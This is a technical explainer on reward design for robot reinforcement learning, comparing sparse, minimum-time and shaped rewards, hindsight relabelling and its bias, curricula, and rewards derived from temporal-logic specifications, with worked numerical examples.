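A dense reward can speed up learning and still leave the robot with a worse policy. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target on an open surface, where the straight-line distance is a reasonable guide. They compared three rewards, with 30 runs for each:

- The guiding reward is minus the distance to the target outside it, and 1 for every step inside it.
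- The contact reward is 1 for every step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the fingertip has reached the target and almost stopped.

The arms learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, where their progress also varied more. But after training, the arms that had used the minimum-time reward reached a large target in about a third of the time the others took, and a small one in about half the time. They also stayed on the target longer.

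Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward. The minimum-time arms did as well as the guided ones on the large target and better on the small one. The guiding reward therefore didn't favour slower arms, and training with that reward had failed to find the best policy for it.

One possible reason is that the total guiding reward depends little on speed. In a 1,000-step episode, an arm that arrives after 20 steps instead of 10 loses only about 1% of its total reward. Under the minimum-time reward, the same delay doubles the total penalty. A network that estimates returns with a small percentage error could easily fail to detect the 1% difference.

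The comparison also changed more than the reward. Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps, so an arm that arrived after 50 steps spent the other 950 near the target. A minimum-time episode ended on arrival and a new one began, so the arm could practise reaching many more times in the same amount of training. The requirement to stop may also have taught it to stay on the target. The experiment shows that the whole minimum-time setup works well, but not how much of the benefit comes from the −1 reward.

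On two physical robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guided ones. Across five runs of a crystal-alignment task in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that received −1 per step and 100 for success learned more slowly than agents with a dense reward but eventually performed just as well. So the claim that agents learn faster with dense rewards is well supported, but whether sparse rewards produce better final policies may depend on the task.

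### Counting chance successes before training

The minimum-time arms could learn because they sometimes reached the target by accident. Vasan and colleagues suggest measuring how often this happens before training begins, by running the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and counting how many times it reaches the goal. They consider ten hits enough.

The number comes from their learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, which stores past steps and learns from random batches of 256. If ten of every 20,000 steps reach the goal, about one batch in eight contains such a step. The store holds 100,000 steps, so at that rate it would contain about 50 of them.

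PPO doesn't keep old steps this way, so ten hits may not be enough for it. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's setup, each update uses 1,024 new steps. At the same hit rate, about 60% of updates would contain no hits.

If the robot gets too few hits, the engineer can change the time limit before changing the reward. A longer limit gives the robot more time to reach the goal by chance, but it can also leave the robot stuck somewhere unhelpful. For a Franka robot arm that had to move its camera close to a bean bag, Vasan and colleagues counted an average of 12.6 hits with a 3-second limit, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. In simulation, the time limits that gave more hits also led to better learning.

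They then trained four physical robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward, five runs each.

| Robot and goal | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training time, without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | At least 12.6 with the shorter limits | 1.1 hours |
| UR5 arm, red shape on a screen | 14.4 | 1.1 hours |
| Create mobile robot, green note | 18.8 | 1.25 hours |
| Vector mobile robot, its charger | 11 | 4.4 hours |

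All four robots had more than ten hits and learned their tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot with fewer hits would fail. The threshold is best treated as a quick check, which took 13 to 33 minutes on these robots.

Other work also links learning from a reward for success alone to how often the policy already succeeds. In Vastola and Rajan's model, the reward moves the policy towards the target at a speed proportional to the probability of hitting it, so at the same distance, a robot with half the chance of a hit learns half as fast. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that solve puzzles by generating video. A reward for success alone was enough in mazes, which the models could often solve before this training, but it gave little useful guidance in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where they almost never succeeded at first.

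The hit rate helps reconcile the navigation results. If an untrained robot reaches the goal often enough, the sparse reward is a good starting point, and guidance mainly speeds up learning, at the risk of a worse policy. If the robot almost never reaches the goal, guidance is worth adding if it leads along a route the robot can take. In open space, the straight-line distance may be good enough. Among obstacles, the shortest path is usually safer if a map is available for training, although the loops with the small view show that it can still fail.

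Agents that rarely succeed completely don't always need extra guidance, because a reward at the end can also give credit for partial success. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine training signals on planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering goods, using the same PPO settings for each. Agents rewarded only at the end solved 40.4% of the problems, and adding a potential raised this to just 41.6%, often with much longer plans. But the final reward counted how many parts of the goal the agent had achieved, so an agent that completed three parts out of five earned more than one that completed two. Although this reward came only at the end, it wasn't rare, which may be why adding a potential helped so little.

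## Ways to learn while keeping the sparse reward

An engineer can keep the sparse reward even when a robot almost never reaches its goal, either by getting more information out of each failed attempt or by starting the robot in places where success is easy.

### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a failed attempt to reach one goal as a successful attempt to reach another. The policy and the Q-function take the goal $g$ as an extra input, so $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a,g)$.

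Suppose the robot on the lava grid is trying to reach (7,7). It moves forward twice, turns right and moves down to (3,2), where its time runs out. Under the goal reward, all four steps earn 0. The program stores these steps, then stores them again with (3,2) as the goal, which changes the last reward to 1. The table shows the Q-values after the program replays the steps from last to first, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a learning rate of 1 and all entries starting at 0.

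| Step | Goal (7,7) | Goal (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from (1,1) | 0 | 0.97 |
| Forward from (2,1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Turn right at (3,1) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Forward from (3,1) to (3,2) | 0 | 1 |

Relabelling wouldn't help the robot reach (7,7) if every goal had a separate table entry. A neural network can generalise between goals because reaching neighbouring cells usually takes similar actions. As the robot improves, its attempts end further away, so the relabelled goals gradually become harder.

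The method needs a way to tell which goal each state achieves. It also needs a learning algorithm that can use steps the robot took while pursuing a different goal. Q-learning and Soft Actor-Critic can do this, but PPO in its usual form can't.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the idea on a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the string matches a target. DQN alone solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, while DQN with relabelling solved it for up to 50 bits, a length with about $10^{15}$ possible strings.

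They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The actor-critic method DDPG solved none of these tasks with a sparse reward. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, although half of the lifting episodes started with the box already in the gripper. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight goals that the arm reached later in the same attempt. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the team retrained it with noise added to the box's position.

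Training with rewards based on the box's distance from the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push could move it away from the target and lower the reward.

The method is still in use. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes it as the canonical technique for sparse rewards and lists versions for language-model agents, and *MEMENTO* (2026) uses it as a baseline. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) extends it to robots that follow written directions. The program writes new directions that match the route the robot took, instead of replacing the destination.

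*120 Minutes and a Laptop* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used relabelling to train real robots to find the place shown in a photograph. A robot first drives around at random, while a laser sensor keeps it from hitting obstacles. The program then relabels the recordings, using images from later in the same drive or from elsewhere in the data as goals, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot's recent views are similar enough to the goal image. Collecting the data and training the policy took less than two hours on a laptop. The program leaves out close-up views of blank walls, because using them as goals made the robot perform worse.

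### A robot that has to drive away from its goal

Distance rewards are a particularly poor fit for vehicles that can't move sideways. Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*, trained a simulated 100-kilogram rover whose front and rear wheels both steer. The rover can't turn on the spot, so it often has to drive away from a nearby target to line up with it.

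Suppose the target is 1 metre to the rover's side, and the rover first has to pull forward 0.8 metres. Its distance from the target grows to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.28$ metres. If the reward is minus the distance, the rover earns less during this part of the manoeuvre than it would by standing still. Like the arm that kept holding its Lego brick, it may never learn to complete the manoeuvre, even if completing it would give the highest return.

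Deflesselle and colleagues therefore used a sparse reward with safety penalties:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| More than 15 cm from the target | −1 |
| Within 15 cm of the target | +1 |
| Less than 5 cm from the obstacle | −10 |
| Outside the 8-metre-square work area | −100 |

They relabelled each step with 16 goals from later in the same attempt. This changes only the first two rewards, because the obstacle and the boundary stay where they are. The trained rover reached 97% of targets in the training configuration and 95% with a new random set of targets. An existing reward-shaping method reached 29% and 24%.

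The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods differ in other ways. Deflesselle and colleagues also used only one training seed and one fixed obstacle, didn't test on a physical rover, and didn't report collisions separately.

Even with these penalties, a risky route can earn a higher return than a safe one. Each step too close to the obstacle earns 9 less than an ordinary step. Without discounting, a route that spends two steps there has a higher return if it saves more than 18 steps, or 0.45 seconds at the rover's 40 steps per second. The boundary penalty is better matched to the other rewards, because the rover can't improve its return by leaving the area. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rover that never arrives has a return of about −100, and one that leaves the area also gets −100 in total, however early it leaves.

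### When success was luck

Relabelling can make a dangerous route look safe. Suppose a short route leads through a gap where the robot has a 75% chance of getting stuck. The robot tries to cross 100 times and succeeds 25 times. The program stores each crossing step once with the original goal, the far side, and eight more times with the place where the attempt ended as the goal.

For the 25 successes, that place is the far side. For the 75 failures, it is the gap, so the extra copies of those steps contain no information about reaching the far side. Among the steps that have the far side as their goal, 225 out of 300 now end in success, so the crossing seems to work 75% of the time when it really works 25%.

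Suppose the short route across the gap takes 6 actions, a safe detour takes 16, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The detour is worth 0.46 and the short route 0.19, but after relabelling the short route appears to be worth 0.58, so the robot will choose it.

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that relabelling causes no such bias when the same action always has the same result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. They also give an extreme example of what can happen otherwise, in which one action throws the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Relabelling makes this action look like a reliable way to reach wherever the agent landed, so the agent learns to choose it every time.

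Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the bias. If $g$ is a relabelled goal, the probability of the next state $s'$ in the relabelled data is

$$P(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s,a)}\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $P(g \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the program will later choose $g$ as the new goal. In the example, the program always chooses the far side after a crossing, but only 25% of the time after an attempt to cross. The ratio is 4, which raises the apparent chance of success from 25% to 100% in the relabelled copies.

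Dividing by the ratio would not be enough to correct this, because the relabelled copies contain no failures with the far side as their goal. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in samples with random goals, chosen regardless of what happened in the attempt. If half the samples for the far side are relabelled copies and half have random goals, 62.5% of them are successes. The correction gives each success a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of 2, which restores the true proportions of 25% and 75%. A second output of the neural network estimates the probabilities needed to calculate these weights.

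In a simulated driving task, the car trained with ordinary relabelling learned to run a red light, while the car trained with the correction waited. In a task where a robot throws a ball that wind may blow off course, the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. A physical robot that had to get round an obstacle succeeded in six of ten trials with the correction and four of ten without it, a difference too small to show much.

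Large weights make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues limit them. Performance was best when they kept the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the example above, those limits would leave the apparent success rate at about 50%, so some of the bias would remain. The correction also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

Earlier corrections were less complete. *ARCHER* (2018) weights real and relabelled goals differently, but its weights don't follow from the bias formula. Schramm and colleagues argue that the proof behind Bias-Corrected HER is faulty because it treats the outcome of a step as independent of the relabelled goal. Blier and Ollivier avoid the bias by directly calculating the average effect of an extremely sparse reward, but their methods produce noisier updates.

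### Starting near the goal

If the engineer can choose where attempts begin, the robot can learn the last part of the route first. In the ten-move corridor, the robot would start in the tenth cell, then in the ninth once it has learned the tenth, and so on back to the first. If a wrong move ends the attempt, the robot makes one wrong move on average in each new cell before it finds the right one, and then follows the route it already knows. Learning the whole corridor then takes 65 moves on average, compared with 4,117 when every attempt starts in the first cell.

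Suitable starting points are harder to find for a vehicle with momentum. A car that must pass through the goal heading east at 1 metre per second could have been 10 centimetres to the west a tenth of a second earlier, but not 10 centimetres to the north. *BaRC* (Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) calculates the possible starting points with backward reachability. For a target set $\mathcal{F}$ and a short time $T$, the backward reachable set contains every state from which some sequence of controls brings the robot into $\mathcal{F}$ after time $T$.

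One method keeps the reward the same throughout training and changes the states from which the robot starts. It begins with the backward reachable set of a goal state and trains the robot from states in this set, mixed with older starting states so that the robot doesn't forget them. Once the robot succeeds from enough of the states, the method calculates a new set around the ones the robot has mastered.

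The engineer must know the goal region and be able to start the simulator in any state, including ones where the robot is already moving. The program also needs equations for how the robot moves. These can be approximate because they only determine the starting points, and training uses the full simulator. Computing exact sets takes too long for systems with more than about five state variables, so Ivanovic and colleagues split the equations into smaller parts.

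They tested the method with PPO on a simulated car that had to reach a position with a particular speed and heading. In all five runs, the car learned to reach the goal from more than 95% of 100 test positions. With an earlier method, which finds new starting points by taking random actions from old ones, it succeeded from only 20% to 40%. Random actions carry a moving car forwards past the goal, but the useful starting points are before the goal. PPO without a curriculum almost never succeeded.

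In a second task, a simulated drone restricted to two dimensions had to fly past obstacles to a goal. It learned to reach the goal in all ten runs with the backward curriculum, but with plain PPO it learned to hover, which avoided collisions. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal to plain PPO only made the drone hover slightly closer, below an obstacle. The successful drones flew very aggressively because the reward didn't require them to stop at the goal.

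### Switching rewards during training

Training can also start with a dense reward and then switch to a sparse one, as Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*. They trained a simulated arm to reach for a block and to lift it. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of 1.4 centimetres.

The dense reward for reaching is $1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the gripper and the block. At a true distance of 5 centimetres, the reward should be 0.54, but a 1.4-centimetre error in $d$ can change it to anything from 0.44 to 0.65. The sparse reward tests whether the arm has completed a stage of the task, and this test was always accurate in the experiments.

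On the lifting task, the arm succeeded 99% of the time when it trained with the dense reward first and the sparse reward afterwards. It succeeded 65% of the time with the dense reward alone and 60% with the sparse reward alone, with all three rates averaged over three seeds. The sparse reward for lifting also included rewards for touching and grasping the block, so it gave more guidance than a reward for success alone.

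Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, recommend the opposite order, inspired by how toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents start with a reward only at the goal and later also receive potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls. The team tried switching after roughly 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12 of training and ran each setting at least six times. The table shows performance scores, which use a different scale for each task. For the two switching schedules, the score is the best from the three switching times.

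| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Dense to sparse | Sparse to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0 | 64.2 | 0 | 94.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 142.4 | 168.9 |
| Moving a cart with a balanced pole to a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 14.6 |
| Finding a goal in a cluttered 3D playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 25.8 |

Taking the best of three switching times favours the switching schedules, and the timing mattered a lot. With the two earlier switches, the arm scored about 66, hardly better than with the dense reward alone. For the spacecraft, one switching time gave an average score of only 63, with a standard deviation of 161.

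The two studies disagree partly because their dense rewards have different faults. Luo and colleagues' reward contains measurement errors, so the arm benefits from finishing training with a reward that has none. Park and colleagues' reward uses exact positions and leaves the best policy unchanged, so removing it helps less. Its disadvantage comes early in training, when it draws agents straight towards the goal, so they see less of their surroundings. In the playroom, agents that started with the sparse reward explored in more directions.

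The dense-to-sparse schedule also did badly in the 2025 study because the switch came too early, in the first quarter of training, when the arm had probably not learned to reach the target. After the switch, the arm almost never received a reward. Luo and colleagues intended the switch to come after the dense reward had produced a reasonably good policy, but Park and colleagues didn't test a switch that late.

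It is less clear why the early sparse phase helped the arm, which scored 0 when trained with the sparse reward alone. The arm probably received almost no reward before the switch, so the benefit may have come from the varied experience it stored for later training.

### Demonstrations and exploration bonuses

Demonstrations give a robot examples of success that it doesn't have to find by chance. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) added demonstrations to training on the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks from the original relabelling work, and kept the sparse reward. The arm did much better than with relabelling alone. Without demonstrations, relabelling always failed at lifting when no episode started with the box in the gripper.

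Some methods turn demonstrations into a dense reward. In *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) give a robot arm a bonus of $\alpha^n$ whenever its camera image closely resembles one from a demonstration, where $n$ is the number of steps left in the demonstration after that image and $\alpha$ is below 1. This draws the arm towards the demonstrated route even if a better one exists.

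The bonus can also reward lingering. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the penalty per step is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an arm that stays one step short of success indefinitely earns a discounted total of 80, so the reward for finishing has to exceed 80.

Exploration bonuses need no examples. A common version adds a reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ for visiting a state for the $N$th time, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that such a bonus led to some progress on the sliding task and none on the other two. Park and colleagues found that agents with novelty bonuses discovered many different states but had difficulty focusing on the goal. A novelty bonus can also encourage the robot to enter a hazard such as lava, because its first fall takes it to a new state.

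## Rewards computed from a formal description of the task

In some tasks, the correct action depends on what the robot has already done. Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right, and must visit cell 5 and then cell 1. It should go right from cell 3 at the start, and left when it returns to cell 3 after visiting cell 5. A deterministic policy based only on the robot's position takes the same action both times, so it never completes the task.

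A reward based on position alone doesn't work either. If entering B earns 1, the robot earns most by going straight there. If entering A also earns 1, a robot at A can earn 1 every two moves by stepping out and back in, while crossing to B takes four moves. The engineer wants to reward B only after A, but the robot's position doesn't show whether it has been to A.

### Tasks that no state-based reward expresses

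Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a state-based reward can express. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all these policies earn the highest possible return and all others earn less. They proved that some tasks have no such reward.

On a grid where the state is the robot's position, the rule "always move in the same direction" allows four policies, one for each direction. But if a reward makes going right everywhere and going up everywhere both optimal, then right and up are both optimal actions in every cell. A policy that goes right in some cells and up in others is then also optimal, although it breaks the rule. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward only if it contains every policy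 that picks from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one, though the acceptable ones needn't all earn the same. For some tasks, no reward function meets even this requirement. Suppose a robot passes two doors and must ring at one and knock at the other, in either order. The reward function has four numbers, one for ringing and one for knocking at each door. The two acceptable policies, ring-then-knock and knock-then-ring, together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, ringing twice and knocking twice. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

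Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment.

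These results hold for a fixed description of the state, but an engineer can change that description. If the state at the second door includes what the robot did at the first, the reward function can reward doing the opposite.

### Adding progress to the state

An automaton is a systematic way to add the memory a task requires. It consists of a few stages and the conditions for moving between them. For "visit A, then B, then C", the stages are "nothing done", "A done", "A and B done" and "finished". A program updates the stage as the robot moves, and the robot learns a policy that depends on both its position and the stage. Because the stage is now part of the state, a reward can depend on it and still be state-based. On a grid of 25×25 cells, the four stages increase the number of states from 625 to 2,500.

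The automaton often comes from a formula in linear temporal logic, a language that engineers first used to check computer systems. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The lava task is

$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lava},$$

which means that the robot eventually reaches the goal and never touches lava. The three visits are F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)). Standard programs turn such formulas into automata. The approach also covers tasks with no end: *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses pairs of robot state and automaton state for a robot that must keep circling through several places while avoiding a dangerous one.

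### A reward proportional to the chance of success

Balakrishnan and colleagues use automata whose conditions are inequalities on the robot's coordinates, such as $x \geq 22$ and $y \geq 22$ for a region in one corner. Their base reward is a constant $d_{\max}$ when the robot first enters the finished stage and 0 otherwise. The automaton never leaves that stage, so every episode has a total reward of either $d_{\max}$ or 0. Without discounting, the expected return of a policy is therefore

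$$V^\pi = d_{\max} \cdot \Pr(\text{success}).$$

A policy with a higher return always has a higher probability of completing the task within the time limit. Circling, lingering near A or visiting the places in the wrong order earns no reward. But the reward is sparse, so the robot has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it receives any.

To guide the robot, they add shaping based on an estimate of the distance it still has to travel. The estimate $\Phi(s,q)$ for position $s$ and stage $q$ is the distance to the next region plus the distances between the regions after that. If the automaton offers several routes, the estimate uses the shortest. Each step then earns

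$$R + \Phi(s,q) - \Phi(s',q').$$

The signs are the reverse of the usual ones because $\Phi$ is a distance, which should fall.

In their largest task, A is the top right corner of a 25×25 grid, B the bottom right and C the top left. We can work out the estimate for a robot in the middle, at (12,12), by counting horizontal and vertical steps. The distance between two regions is the most steps the robot could need to get from a cell in one to the nearest cell in the other, which is 22 from A to B and 43 from B to C.

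| Stage | Distance to next region | Distance between later regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 20 | 22 + 43 | 85 |
| A done | 19 | 43 | 62 |
| A and B done | 19 | 0 | 19 |

A step to the right earns 1 in the first two stages, because A and B are on the right. In the third stage it loses 1, because C is on the left.

### Four tasks on a grid

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this guidance with Q-learning on robots that slipped sideways on 10% of their moves, using five seeds per setting. They compared it with the sparse reward alone and with an earlier reward based on the number of stages remaining. On some tasks they also tested a method that stores the robot's recent history in the state.

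In the first task, the robot had 15 steps to reach a corner region of a 6×6 grid. The distance guidance reached a 100% success rate fastest. The stage count did exactly as well as the sparse reward, because the only useful stage change happens when the robot reaches the corner region.

The second task was to patrol two cells of a 4×4 grid, visiting them within five steps of each other. Counting stages did poorly here because it led the robot into local optima. The history method did poorly when the researchers extended the period it had to track by a few steps, because the number of possible histories grew too fast.

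The 25×25 sequence showed the largest difference. Robots trained with the sparse reward or the stage count learned nothing useful in 50,000 epochs, while robots with the distance guidance learned to complete the sequence relatively quickly. The stage count gives no guidance until the robot has reached A, which it rarely does by chance.

In the last task, on a 16×16 grid with obstacles, the robot could reach D through A and B or through C. The route through C had fewer stages, but walls made it much longer. Visiting C reduced the number of remaining stages from two to one, whereas visiting A left it at two, so the stage count drew the robot towards the longer route. The distance guidance and the plain sparse reward, which does not favour either route until the robot completes one, both worked far better than the stage count.

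The distance guidance ignores walls, as the straight-line potential did on the lava grid. *Overcoming Exploration* (Cai, Aasi and colleagues, 2022) uses a path planner to find a collision-free route to each region in turn. It rewards the robot for new progress along this route, as Luo and Cai later did with their graph of waypoints.

### Episodes that run out of time

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that their shaping leaves the highest achievable success probability unchanged, citing the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. As published, though, their potential is 0 only when the task is finished. In an episode that runs out of time, the robot keeps whatever guidance it has earned so far. Over a whole episode, the guidance adds up to the starting distance minus the distance left at the end, so the expected return is

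$$\Phi_{\text{start}} + d_{\max}\,p - (1-p)\,D,$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $D$ is the average distance left after a failure.

Suppose the success reward is 10. One policy succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise stops 10 cells away. Another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise stops 1 cell away. Leaving out the starting distance, which is the same for both, the first scores $5 - 5 = 0$ on average and the second scores $4 - 0.6 = 3.4$, so the policy that succeeds less often gets a higher shaped reward.

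A success reward above 44 would put these two policies in the right order, but policies with closer success rates could need a much larger one. The problem disappears if some policy always succeeds, because that policy gets the full success reward and has no distance left. This may be why the problem didn't show up in the experiments, where the robots reached a success rate of 100% on at least the first task. The general remedy, which Müller and Kudenko also recommend, is to set the potential to 0 at the time limit as well.

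Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that a slightly looser condition is enough in tasks without discounting. All failed episodes must end with the same potential, and successful ones with an equal or higher potential. The expected return is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the success probability. The distance guidance breaks this condition because it gives more credit to failures that end closer to the goal.

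### Paying for each completed stage

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward for each change of stage. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The reward machine moves to its second stage when the robot reaches the coffee machine. If the robot then enters the office, it finishes the task and earns a reward of 1, but it earns nothing for entering the office without coffee.

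This reward is still sparse. Bahrpeyma points out that a reward machine describes the structure of a reward and is not in itself a form of shaping. To add shaping, the engineer can define a potential over the machine's stages or reward each stage directly. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shows how much shaping can help even in short sequences. With shaping, its agent learned a three-step task in 75 episodes. Without shaping, the average success probability over the same number of episodes was 5.67%, although the agent did eventually learn the task.

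In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) trained a simulated satellite to photograph targets on Earth, rewarding each stage of the task. Every three minutes, the satellite chose between charging, slowing its reaction wheels and two imaging modes. It had to take five sharp images in alternating modes, without letting its power fall below 20% or its wheel speeds rise above 80% of their maximum. The automaton for this task has seven stages.

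When the satellite received a reward only for finishing the task, 38.9% of the trained policy's flights ended in spacecraft failure. When it also received a reward for each change of stage and a penalty of 1 for breaking a safety rule, the failure rate was 1.4%. Reed and colleagues attribute nearly all of the difference to the sparsity of the first reward, which left the policy far from optimal after the same amount of training.

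They acknowledge that rewarding stages weakens the link between reward and success probability. Suppose each of the first four images earns 0.2 and the fifth earns 1. A policy that takes all five images half the time and none otherwise has an expected return of $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$. A policy that always takes four images, but gets the fifth only 20% of the time, has an expected return of $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$. The second policy earns more although it completes the task less than half as often. The satellite can collect each bonus only once per sequence, so this advantage does not come from repeating a stage. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also points out that one-off milestone bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which behaviour earns most.

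In Reed and colleagues' experiments, policies with higher returns still tended to succeed more often. An engineer who wants a guarantee can turn the stage bonuses into a potential, so that a failed episode loses them at the end.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that converting a formula into an automaton usually loses the boundaries between subtasks, their priorities and any measure of how well the robot did each one. The paper instead describes the task as a tree of subtasks, which it uses to compute dense rewards, order the training and diagnose failures.

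### What training can't guarantee

The task "eventually reach the goal" sets no deadline, so no one can say in advance how much training is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain this with a robot that has two actions. On each try, one action takes it to the goal with probability $p$, the other takes it to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise it stays put. The right policy is to repeat the first action, which eventually reaches the goal with certainty. But until the robot has left its starting place during training, it can only guess which action that is.

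To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

tries. For a 90% chance of choosing correctly, that is 161 tries if $p$ is 0.01, 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The engineer doesn't know $p$, so no fixed amount of training is certain to be enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right action reaches the goal only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a wrong guess barely reduces the robot's chance of success. Yang and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment, after an amount of training that doesn't depend on unknown probabilities, if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the robot has satisfied the formula. Balakrishnan and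 colleagues' tasks meet this condition because they all have time limits. Yang and Littman's result doesn't rule out guarantees for other tasks if the engineer knows the smallest transition probability in advance.

Discounting also avoids the problem, because it gives the distant future little weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the guarantees to a broad class of objectives, roughly those whose value a program can estimate to any required accuracy from a long enough initial stretch of behaviour. This class includes discounted rewards but excludes objectives that require something to happen "eventually", with no deadline.

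The drawback of a discounted reward is that the robot may accept more risk to finish sooner. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) uses a discounted minimum-time reward for a drone that must visit two regions in order without knowing exactly where they are. Violating the temporal logic formula adds a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The total is then −100 no matter when the violation happens, the same as for never finishing. This removes the incentive to fail early that the minimum-time reward could create on the lava grid.

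But the reward doesn't rank policies by their chance of success. Suppose a different robot can take a 10-step route with a 10% chance of breaking the formula, or a 50-step route with no risk. Their returns are

$$-100 + 100 \times 0.9 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -18.6 \quad\text{and}\quad -100 + 100 \times 0.99^{50} \approx -39.5,$$

so the robot takes the risky route. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 reverses the order, but also makes learning slower.

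### When the formula is wrong

Computing the reward from a formula prevents mistakes in translating the formula into a reward, but the formula itself can still be wrong, and an omission from it can do as much harm as a missing term in a handwritten reward. Reed and colleagues trained their satellite with and without the safety rules in the formula, then tested each policy in 1,000 simulated flights.

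| Task | Safety rules in the formula | Completed the imaging | Broke a safety rule | Spacecraft failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | No | 99.6% | 27.1% | 3.4% |
| One image | Yes | 99.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Five images | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Five images | Yes | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The policies trained without the rules did slightly better at the task, so an engineer who checked only the imaging formula would have chosen the more dangerous policy each time. A shield added after training kept violations below 1% whether or not a policy had been trained with the rules, but this required someone to write down the safety rules.

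A formula can also mean something other than what its author intended. F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F C)) looks like "visit A, then B, then C", but a robot that visits C first and then A, B and C also satisfies it. That is a serious mistake if A is a washing station and C is a clean room. The engineer has to add a clause such as ¬C U A, which keeps the robot out of C until it has reached A.

People are poor at spotting such errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, whether sets of formulas would keep a robot safe and let it win a game of capture the flag. Their answers were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the formulas, so they did worse on faulty sets than on valid ones. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) likewise found several misconceptions about temporal logic in surveys of researchers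 and learners.

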